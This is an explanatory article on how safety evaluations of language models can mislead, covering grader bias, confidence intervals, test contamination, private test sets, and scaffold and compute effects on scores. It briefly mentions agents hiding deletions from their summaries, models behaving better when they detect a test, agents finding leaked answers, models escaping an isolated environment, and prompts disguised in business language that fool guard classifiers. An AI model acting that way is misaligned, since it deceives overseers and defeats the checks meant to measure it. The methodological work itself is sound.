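# Statistical validity of safety evaluations of language models scored by automated graders

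## What a safety score measures and how it can be wrong

To evaluate a language model's safety, evaluators send it a set of prompts and count how many of its responses break a rule. The rule might forbid the model from giving instructions for making a weapon, or forbid an agent from deleting files that its user never mentioned. The result is usually a percentage, which developers report in system cards, the documents they publish alongside a new model. Readers compare these percentages from one version to the next.

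Often a second language model, the grader, labels the responses instead of a person reading each one. It compares each response with written criteria, and only its labels go into the percentage. Papers also call the grader an LLM judge or an autograder. *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that researchers moved to graders because marking by hand is expensive and slow. A published score therefore depends on the model under test, the grader, the prompts and the software that connects them, and any of these can make the percentage inaccurate.

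### One prompt through the pipeline

An item is a single test prompt or task, such as a request for a text message that would trick a bank customer into giving up a password.

Each test item reaches the model through a scaffold, the software that adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), sets a length limit, and may supply tools, memory, retries or a way of splitting the work among several model calls. The scaffold for a chat test can be a few lines of code, while an agent test may need a browser, a command line and a loop that keeps the model working until it stops or runs out of budget. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, argues that a score describes this whole configuration, including the stopping rule and the grader. A claim about the model alone needs a larger study design, for instance one with several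 scaffolds per model and several models per scaffold.

The model then writes a response by sampling. At each step it computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore get a refusal on one attempt and a usable phishing message on the next, and an evaluator who collects one response per item sees only one of the possible responses.

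The grader then receives the request, the response and a rubric, which sets out explicit criteria for each possible grade. Under this rubric, the grader might have to flag any text that a fraudster could send as it stands, and pass refusals and general explanations of how such scams work. If the rubric doesn't cover a message with the bank's name left blank and a warning attached, the grader will still flag or pass it, and the person reading the final percentage won't know which. Graders can also give marks out of ten or count mistakes, but a violation rate requires each response to be scored 1 if the grader flags it and 0 if the grader passes it.

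In the last step, the evaluator adds up the 1s and divides by the number of items. This gives the flagged rate, the share of responses that the grader labels as violations, which is what developers usually publish. The violation rate is the share that actually break the rule, and no step of the pipeline measures it directly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formalize this gap in *Comparison requires valid measurement* for attack success rates, the usual name for the percentage when the prompts are adversarial. An ideal judge, which they call an oracle, would apply the true criterion *s* to every response. If the rule comes from company policy, *s* is roughly an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks that policy. The evaluator wants conclusions about *s* but has only the values of *J*, the grader that stands in for it.

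### What the grader decides

The question the grader answers depends on the kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains the three main kinds: tests with harmful requests, tests of chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, and an automated audit of the model's behaviour.

When a request is harmful, the model should refuse or answer safely, and the grader decides whether the response contains help that the rules forbid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a check on whether the company's safety policies disallow the model's response or actions. For attackers who adjust their approach over several turns, the card instead uses the criterion of whether the response could meaningfully facilitate the harm. The two criteria can give different results. For example, a recipe for an explosive that would never go off may well break the policy without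 helping anyone cause harm. A model could also get a perfect score by refusing everything, so both companies also test for needless refusals of harmless requests.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether the model can do a harmful thing, such as finding a usable flaw in a piece of software. The grader decides whether the answer is right or the task complete, not whether the model should have helped, and the score counts completed dangerous tasks instead of violations. Refusals spoil the measurement because a model that can do the task but refuses looks the same as one that can't. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, tells evaluators to document whether the model's safeguards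 were on. It also lets them adjust prompts to reduce refusals when they want the upper limit of what a model can do. Anthropic ran its test of automated influence campaigns on both the finished model and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

Conduct tests examine how an agent, a model that works with tools in a loop, carries out a task that may be harmless in itself. The grader reads the transcript of commands, file changes and messages and decides whether any step went beyond what the user authorised. The Astra card's examples of bad conduct in browsing and office work include unauthorised transactions, lost data and bypassing controls. A grader that read only the agent's closing message could miss all of this, because an agent can delete a folder during the task and leave that out of its summary. OpenAI therefore designs its agentic tests to judge the actions as well as the final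 response. Conduct tests are a type of what the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

### A fall from 12% to 8%

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model is safer than its old one. Evaluators send both models the same 400 harmful requests, keep one response per request from each model, and pass all the responses to the grader. The grader flags 48 of the old model's responses (12%) and 32 of the new model's (8%).

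Chouldechova and colleagues call the statement that 8 is less than 12 descriptive, meaning that it covers only these attacks, these settings and these verdicts. Calling one model "safer" is a broader claim. They compare it to a clinical trial in which more patients survive three years on a new treatment than on the old one. Doctors want to know whether the result holds for patients who were never in the trial, and whether three-year survival is the right measure if the treatment has bad side effects. Similarly, the developer with two models has to answer whether the result holds beyond these tests and whether the score is the right measure of safety.

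The estimand is the exact quantity that evaluators want a score to estimate. The old model's 12% could be an estimate of the violation rate on these 400 requests, on all requests of the same kind, or on whatever the public sends the model in an ordinary week. Many published scores should not be read in the last way. For example, OpenAI built its main benchmark of harmful conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns in its card that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

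Weighting changes the estimand too. Suppose 300 of the 400 requests concern fraud and 100 concern weapons, and the grader flags 42 of the old model's responses on fraud (14%) and 6 on weapons (6%). Averaging over all 400 requests gives 12%, while weighting the two subjects equally gives 10%. Both figures are correct, but for different estimands, which is why Huang wants the target mix stated along with the score.

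The number of attempts also affects the score. When OpenAI tests a model against adaptive attackers, it counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts. A model that gives unsafe help in 1% of attempts, independently each time, has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred attempts.

An estimand can be precise and still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining bad behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A program could check for that word without error.

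### Chance error

If the evaluators want the score to describe all requests of this kind, their 400 requests are a sample, and another 400 would have given a somewhat different percentage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a large, unseen population of questions, which lets him use the ordinary tools of experimental science. This assumption is generous, since people who write safety prompts rarely draw them at random, but it makes it possible to estimate how much the score would vary by chance.

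That size is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and its long-run average, due to chance. For yes-or-no labels Miller gives the textbook formula

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *p* is the flagged rate and *n* the number of items. For the old model this is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400), or about 1.6 percentage points. It takes in both the luck of which requests ended up in the test and the luck of which response the model happened to sample for each.

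The usual 95% confidence interval is the range from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which gives 8.8% to 15.2% for the old model and 5.3% to 10.7% for the new one. The 95% means that if the evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh requests and computed a range each time, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the long-run flagged rate. The overlap between the two models' ranges doesn't settle whether the models differ. Because both models answered the same requests, the right calculation uses the difference between their results.

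The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, the number of requests, so four times as many requests halve it. An evaluator with enough money can make chance error as small as she likes.

### Bias, and why more prompts don't cure it

Bias is error that pushes a score in one direction and does not shrink with more data. The grader is one source of bias. Sensitivity and specificity measure its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true violations it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses it leaves unflagged.

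Suppose experts review the old model's 400 responses by hand and find 40 violations and 360 acceptable responses. The grader flagged 36 of the 40 violations, a sensitivity of 90%, and passed 348 of the 360 acceptable responses, a specificity of 96.7%. It flagged 48 responses in total, 36 correctly and 12 wrongly, so the developer publishes a violation rate of 12% when the rate in these responses is 10%. The grader errs far more often on violations (one in ten) than on acceptable responses (one in thirty), but the score is still too high because there are nine times as many acceptable responses, so the grader wrongly flags 12 responses and misses only 4 violations.

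The table shows the effect of using more requests. It assumes that the true violation rate stays at 10%, that the grader keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, and that the flagged rate is exactly 12% each time.

| Requests | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the flagged rate | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 5.6% to 18.4% | 2 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 8.8% to 15.2% | 2 |
| 1,600 | 0.8 | 10.4% to 13.6% | 2 |
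| 40,000 | 0.2 | 11.7% to 12.3% | 2 |

With 400 requests, the interval contains the true 10% only because it is wide. With 1,600 it excludes 10%, and with 40,000 it is a very narrow range around the wrong rate. The formula correctly measures how much the flagged rate varies from sample to sample, and the flagged rate really is close to 12%. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise distinguish reliability, which concerns sampling variation, from validity, which concerns systematic mismeasurement, and they are mostly concerned about validity.

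An identical bias in both models' scores would drop out when the developer subtracts one from the other. Nothing guarantees that it is identical.

### Other explanations for the fall

The new model may really break the rule less often. But other explanations fit the same 48 and 32 flags:

- With other requests of the same kind, or a second response to each of these, the gap might have been two points or nothing.
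- The new model may have met these requests or close variants in training (contamination) and learned to refuse them without learning to refuse fresh ones.
- The developer may have tried several versions of the new model on these 400 requests and kept the one with the lowest score, which rewards luck as well as safety.
- The scaffold may have changed between the tests, with a new system prompt or a tighter length limit that cuts responses off before the harmful part.
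- A fault in the way the provider runs the new model may garble its answers, and garbled answers are not much use to a fraudster.
- The new model may have picked up cues that it was in a test and behaved better than it would with real users.
- The grader may miss more of the new model's violations: if each model committed 40, and the grader caught only 20 of the new one's while raising the same 12 false alarms, it would flag exactly 32.
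- The improvement may be confined to one subject, with flags on fraud falling from 42 to 24 while flags on weapons rise from 6 to 8.

Most of these can also hide an improvement. If the new model explains its refusals at length and the grader mistakes some of those explanations for help, then 8% is too high and the true fall is larger than four points.

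## Choosing the test prompts and checking for contamination

The source of the 400 requests in the invented example determines what the score can describe. An evaluator who wants the violation rate for a kind of request first needs to plan which subjects and sorts of user to include, and how much of each. AILuminate, a safety benchmark (a fixed test reused on many models) from the non-profit MLCommons, has an unusually large plan. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes full sets of 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright, while others imitate a user who knows a little about safety training and adds an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. Three suppliers provided roughly equal numbers of prompts, and volunteers checked samples for realism.

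Equal shares give every hazard enough prompts to measure, but they also determine what the overall score estimates. The score gives weapons of mass destruction the same weight as defamation, though the two are unlikely to be equally common in ordinary traffic. The plan also leaves out skilled attackers who adjust their prompts to the model's replies, and Ghosh and colleagues expect such attackers to get a substantially higher violation rate.

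Many evaluators take their prompts from a published set, which saves money and lets them compare their results with other people's. But the model may have been trained on those prompts.

### How test items reach a model

The most obvious route to contamination is pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, where benchmarks are also published. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) examined six benchmarks made from real software bugs and found more than 85% of the code projects behind them in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training.

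After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on much smaller sets of examples, which for safety training include harmful requests and the right way to handle them. Test prompts can accidentally end up in this data if the people compiling it use the same public collections as the test writers. A developer can also add test prompts deliberately to get a better score.

Even a secret test can leak each time someone uses it. Evaluators usually reach a commercial model through its API, the interface that lets programs send it requests, so every test prompt reaches the developer's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the provider may log these prompts, which may then end up in a later model's training data.

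Finally, an agent can find the answers while the test is running. It may find the benchmark's solutions on the web, or open a code project's version history and find the later fix for the bug it has to repair. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this acquired contamination. It depends on what one model did in one run, so a benchmark's publishers can't rule it out in advance. Cutting off the network helps, but not always. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models under test escaped from their isolated environment.

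They also list ways a model can have learned about an item without seeing the item itself. It may have read the source the question was based on, later news that revealed the answer, or thousands of questions that follow the same pattern. Even a secret test of hacking knowledge draws on published reports of security flaws, all of which the model may have read. For refusal tests, familiarity with the pattern is probably the bigger worry. A model that has learned to refuse anything that looks like a benchmark prompt will also do well on new benchmark prompts, even if it would comply with a clumsily worded request from an ordinary fraudster.

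### How much exposure raises capability scores

Most of the measurements come from tests of mathematics and programming, where answers are clearly right or wrong. The cleanest experiment is by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models from scratch on web text with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, added to it. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, the score jumped to the maximum.

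The researchers then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers in them, but not both. Either change returned the scores to the level of the uncontaminated models, which was almost zero. The largest model had only 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far too few for competition mathematics, so it could score only from memory. A large model would solve some of the altered problems without having memorized them, so its scores would fall less.

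Memorised solutions were also easily disrupted. For models that had seen 1,000 copies, raising the sampling temperature (the randomness of each word choice) from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40. A memorised solution has to be reproduced correctly over hundreds of steps, and one wrong choice ruins it. Short solutions held up better than long ones. This matters for safety tests because a refusal takes only a few words, so a learned refusal should survive random sampling much better than a learned proof.

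In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The training data for one version included half the questions from six benchmarks, each paired with an answer from a stronger model. This contaminated version had an average score of 47.2%, 8.8 points higher than the clean version's 38.4%. After both versions went through reinforcement learning (training by reward) on clean questions, the contaminated one was still 5 points ahead.

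Nobody outside a company can run such an experiment on its flagship model, but outsiders can alter the test and see whether the score holds. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a comparison between 89 programming tasks and altered versions from a benchmark called MaxxBench, which changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of 13 and 16 points are harder to interpret than the laboratory results because the altered tasks may simply be more difficult. The comparison includes no model known to be uncontaminated, whose change in score would show how much more difficult they are.

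The text Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote while working is better evidence of contamination. Terminal-Bench 4.0 marks an agent's work with tests the agent never sees. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges, though the hidden tests check them. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges. A grader searched the model's normal work on 63 tasks for such recalled rules and found candidates in 9, compared with 1 for the model's predecessor. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* replicates an original study by Schaeffer and Räuker, in which the model kept applying a hidden rule after the testers had edited the task to contradict it. It is hard to see how a model could do that by reasoning well about the task.

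The same paper reports that some base models, which are pretrained but not trained as assistants, recite whole tests. After answering one programming question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base would write out the next ones in order with their solutions, including a typing error from the original. It recited 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval. Counting every recited item as wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This correction is harsh, since the model could surely have solved some of those items unaided. It also misses any item that was in the training data but that the model didn't recite.

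SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that models must fix, shows why exposure needs to be separated from other faults. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Many tests also rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. OpenAI found such tests in at least 59.4% (about 82) of the 138 problems it examined, all of which models often failed. Removing the seen problems or repairing the tests would fix only one of the two faults. The faults also interact, because a model can pass a test that rejects correct solutions only by meeting a requirement the task never mentioned, and it may do so because it saw the official fix in training.

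Wu and colleagues tried to measure only the part due to exposure. They inferred whether a code project was in a model's training data by asking the model to complete distinctive passages from their opening words, and then checked whether the official fix was still in the project when training data collection ended. When they removed the problems that met both conditions, the success rates of the top ten leaderboard entries on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% in relative terms (a fall from 50% to 40% would be a 20% drop). The drop shrank from 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models. Part of it may not be due to memorization, since the removed problems could have been easier than the ones that stayed.

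### What exposure does to a safety score

In a test of dangerous capabilities, exposure to the test makes a model look more dangerous. Suppose that a model can solve 30% of hacking tasks it has never seen, and has memorised the solutions to a third of the test. It will score 53%, because it solves all of the memorised third and 30% of the rest. A developer who acts on that figure adds safeguards too early, which is less harmful than adding them too late. But if the developer is comparing a new model with an old one that was contaminated, the old model's inflated score can hide a real increase in capability.

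In a refusal test the error usually runs the other way, because what safety training attaches to a harmful prompt is the refusal. The size of the effect follows from a simple mixture. If the model has learned a share *c* of the prompts, the flagged rate is

flagged rate = (1 − *c*) × rate on unseen prompts + *c* × rate on learned prompts

Learned prompts alone could explain the fall from 12% to 8%. Suppose the new model is no safer than the old one on fresh requests, where the grader would still flag 12% of responses, but it has learned a third of the 400 prompts and always refuses them. The 133 learned prompts would then produce no flags and the other 267 would produce about 32, which is 8% of 400 and matches the count in the example.

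This assumes that the learned prompts are typical of the set, but the prompts that circulate most widely may well be the ones that once drew unsafe responses. If 24 of the old model's 48 flagged responses had come from the learned third of the prompts, learning those prompts would have lowered the score to 6%.

We know how large *c* might be for very few models. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, could check because they had built their own corpus of safety text. BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests, was one of the sources for that corpus, and 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts overlapped with it, 185 of them word for word. Two other refusal tests hardly overlapped with the corpus, with 2 of 520 prompts for AdvBench and 3 of 200 for XSTest. A model that always refused the 196 prompts and violated the rule on 12% of the rest would have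 a violation rate of 9.6% across all 1,000.

That is a worst case, and the experiment gives little reason to think it happened. Lu and colleagues found that safety text late in pretraining kept a model's refusals from weakening in later training. The benefit, averaged over the three tests, was 9.1 points with all prompts included and 8.2 points without the overlapping ones. That 0.9-point difference is about as large as the variation between repeat runs of their experiment. The 196 prompts show that safety training data can contain a standard safety test, but not how much the overlap changed the score. They are also evidence about one research corpus, not the training data of any commercial model.

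In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested guard models, small classifiers that screen requests before they reach a chatbot, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones he wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. With 145 prompts the margin of error is about 8 points, so chance can't explain the 57-point gap.

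Contamination might explain why the guards did worse on the new prompts, but those prompts were also much harder. A typical public prompt asks for a script that hijacks someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, a supposed supplier asks how to get into the company's vendor database, as real suppliers do. Young wrote the new prompts to hide bad intent behind professional language, and the guards as a group misclassified 97% of those with a business framing. A guard trained on no benchmark prompts could still do well on the public prompts and badly on the new ones. Young says that his results can't prove contamination.

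The mix of prompts also differed. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, and a guard that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless ones right. Young's published totals allow a rough correction if we assume that each guard passed all ten harmless new prompts. By this estimate, LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, which shrinks its reported gap from 26 points to about 3. Qwen3Guard still has a large gap, having caught 91% of the harmful public prompts and 29% of the harmful new ones. So something about the new prompts did cause Qwen3Guard to miss more harmful requests. Finding out whether it was their novelty or their disguise would require new prompts as blunt as the public ones.

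Exposure may make a model look less safe, so an evaluator who suspects it can't assume which way it shifts the results. Researchers took a published scenario in which a model under pressure can trade shares on an inside tip, wrote 200 versions with the same meaning, and ran each one 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every run. Llama 3 traded on the tip in more than 85% of runs on the published wording and in about 1% on shorter versions. If exposure to the published text caused this difference, it increased violations, whereas the mixture calculation assumes that exposure reduces them. But violations also rose on new wordings about as long as the original, so the amount of detail in the scenario could explain at least part of the effect. The researchers leave the cause open.

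### Searching for overlap and testing for memory

A developer can search its training data for the test prompts, as Lu and colleagues did, and either remove the matches or report the score without them. This is easy and should be routine. But a search for matching strings misses reworded copies, which can also inflate scores. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's scores to the level of GPT-4's. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it.

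Evaluators can look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Most detection methods rely on models assigning unusually high probability to text they were trained on. Wang and colleagues tested ten methods on models they had contaminated themselves, and measured how often each method ranked a seen question above an unseen one. Guessing would give 50%. Immediately after the contaminated fine-tuning, the best method reached 89% and several simpler ones about 73%. A short round of reinforcement learning lowered the figures for every method, even though most of the score inflation from contamination remained. When the researchers instead contaminated an advanced reasoning model as the last step of its training, almost all the methods did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never seen, so the seen ones no longer stood out.

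Recitation is stronger evidence of contamination when it occurs, because a model that writes out the next test question, including a typing error, has seen the test. But a model may have seen the test without reciting it. Both methods are less effective on refusal tests, which have no distinctive solution to recite, only a prompt and some form of "I can't help with that".

### Paraphrases and fresh prompts

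Evaluators can check for contamination by paraphrasing the prompts, even if they don't know what was in the training data. If the new model violates the rule on 8% of the original prompts and 12% of the paraphrases, it has probably learned the originals. The comparison can fail if safety training has taught the model to refuse the paraphrases too, because the scores will then agree without showing how the model handles other requests. It can also fail if the paraphrase changes more than the wording, as may have happened in the insider-trading scenario, where shorter versions gave very different results. Angulo and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide which changes are permitted before scoring and publish both scores with their intervals.

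Fresh prompts, written to the same plan as the old ones, are a better test, provided that they are equally difficult. The way to check is to give both sets to an older model whose training ended before anyone published the first set. In the example the old model could play this part:

| Old model, published prompts | Old model, fresh prompts | New model, published prompts | New model, fresh prompts | Likeliest reading |
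|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 8% | 8% | The new model is safer |
| 12% | 12% | 8% | 12% | The new model has learned the published prompts |
| 12% | 18% | 8% | 12% | The fresh prompts are harder, and the new model is safer on both sets |

In the last two rows the new model has identical scores, and only the old model's result on the fresh prompts distinguishes them. Young's comparison lacks this column. The method needs many prompts. In the second row the new model improves by 4 points on one set and not at all on the other. With 400 prompts per set, the standard error of the difference between these improvements is about 3 points if all four results are independent, and with 1,000 per set it is 2. Fresh prompts also stop being fresh once someone publishes them, if not sooner.

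### Private test sets

To limit contamination, AILuminate bases its published grades on a confidential set of 12,000 prompts. Ghosh and colleagues drew this official set and a practice set of 12,000 for developers at random from the same pool. Only a tenth of the practice set is openly available, and developers can get the rest on request, though the MLCommons website calls the whole practice set public. AILuminate also has reserve prompts to rotate into the official set and check for overfitting, which is when a model does well on familiar prompts and worse on new ones.

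Because the prompts were divided at random, the two sets should be equally difficult, unlike Young's. A model that hasn't trained on either set should get nearly the same score on both. At a violation rate of 8%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.35 percentage points, so a model that scores one point better on the practice set has very likely learned some of it. The true standard error is somewhat larger if suppliers wrote several prompts as variants of one idea, because related prompts provide less information than independent ones.

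Agreement between the sets is weaker evidence. A developer who trains on the practice prompts also teaches the model the suppliers' style and favourite subjects, which the official set shares. The model can then improve on the official set without improving much on requests from the public. This is Angulo and colleagues' main objection to private sets, which keep only the items themselves out of training. A model may also recognise the style of a test and behave accordingly. MLCommons forbids tuning a model to refuse the benchmark's topics selectively, which would be unnecessary if keeping the prompts secret were enough.

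Readers also have to trust whoever holds a private set. Truong and colleagues worry about organisations that both run a secret test and sell services to the companies they rank. They propose keeping the prompts and answers secret but publishing the design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They compare this with the SAT, the American college admission test, whose active questions are secret while its specifications and validation studies are public. They acknowledge that the comparison fails on logging, because an API provider can keep every question, while a student remembers only a few.

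## Fixing the scaffold, the answer format and the compute budget

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports both scores for the same games. The two runs differed in the scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

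OpenAI had this problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an even larger gap.

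ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness, which compares models from different companies under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter, which measures how well a model plays with the memory features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is meaningless. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, coverage of Astra's launch (including its own) did this by setting Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

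### What the model sees and what it may do

A scaffold determines how much of the earlier conversation the model sees, whether a single call covers the whole task or only part of it, and what the model can do, such as run code, reach the network or revise a draft. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, therefore reports scores for combinations of model and agent software on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

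A scaffold that gives agents too much access can inflate their scores. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, reran SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software bugs, after hiding each project's version history and blocking most network access so that agents couldn't look up the official fix. Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell by 9.1 points, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell by less than 1. Under the looser scaffold, access to leaked answers would therefore have raised Opus 4.8 Max's score by about 8 points relative to Opus 4.6's.

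### Token budgets, time limits and servers

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before they act. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. On the Provider Adapter harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so an evaluator who tried the settings only there would conclude that effort has little effect on the score. Low effort also cost more than maximum effort on the Standard harness, at $38,166 compared with $26,098.

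Limits on response length can change a safety score. In the invented example, suppose the new model writes the same responses as the old one, but the evaluators have lowered the length limit. If the limit cuts off 16 of the 48 flagged responses before the harmful part, the grader will flag 32, and the score will fall from 12% to 8%.

Time limits affect some models much more than others. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave agents eight hours for every task, and most leading models rarely or never ran out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 also sometimes hit its output limit, and the testers hadn't switched on a setting that allows longer output. Its score therefore depends partly on whether its long outputs fit within the limits, but the announcement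 gives no estimate of how many points it lost this way.

The effect of server resources is better measured. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allowances of memory and processing power. Under the strictest, the server shut down a task's environment if it exceeded the recommended amount even for an instant. With no cap, infrastructure errors ended 0.5% of tasks instead of 5.8%, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

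Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure errors to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. For example, on a task that requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points.

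Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory and setting a separate, higher limit at which the server ends the task. The two amounts should be close enough that scores at each differ by no more than chance would produce. Anthropic also suggests distrusting leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the setups match. Hacking tests often run in similar environments, so tight limits probably lower those scores too.

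### Four safety benchmarks, three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured what scaffolds do to safety scores. He tested six models in their February 2026 versions: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. They answered questions from four benchmarks:

- BBQ has questions about people in which a stereotype suggests an answer. Sometimes the passage gives the true answer, and sometimes "unknown" is correct.
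- TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions.
- The sycophancy test checks whether a model agrees with an opinion that the user has just expressed.
- A mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench has 125 harmful prompts, which the model should refuse, and 375 harmless ones that look suspicious, which it should answer.

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the critic scaffold, the model reviews its draft in a second call and may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers. Gringras registered his main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and he scored 60,112 responses after exclusions.

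Direct answers were safe 75.9% of the time. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras chose in advance for an equivalence test (a test of whether a difference is too small to matter). Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

The 7.3-point fall depends on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ, left sycophancy scores almost unchanged, and raised scores on the refusal benchmark by 8.4. Weighting the four benchmarks equally instead of by number of responses would shrink the fall to about 5 points. The gain on the refusal benchmark came from fewer needless refusals, which fell from 57.1% to 37.1% for GPT-5.2, but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful prompts under map-reduce, 83.2% instead of 94.4%.

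Averages over models can hide even more variation. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%, yet the average over five models rose by just 0.4 points. (Gringras excluded Gemini because the provider had served the wrong version.) One possible explanation is that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's politics or opinions. Opus repeated them in half its items and resisted the user's view in only 18.7% of those, compared with 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4 repeated them in about a quarter of its items. But the items with repeated views may have differed in other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that the repetition caused the sycophancy.

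The critic's small average effect is similarly misleading. With the critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer, while the TruthfulQA score rose by 4.1 points.

### How map-reduce loses the answer options

A scaffold might split up a four-option multiple-choice question about what happens to swallowed chewing gum. The model first receives the whole question and writes sub-questions, perhaps one on digestion and one on what gum contains. A separate call, or worker, answers each sub-question without access to the original question or its options. A final call receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers and has to pick a letter, but the workers' answers may not address the correct option.

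Gringras traced 723 calls to see where the options went. Option markers such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, since some items had no options to begin with. They appeared in only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers. He then gave the options back to every worker and compared the results on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Safe answers, map-reduce | Safe answers, map-reduce with options restored |
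|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
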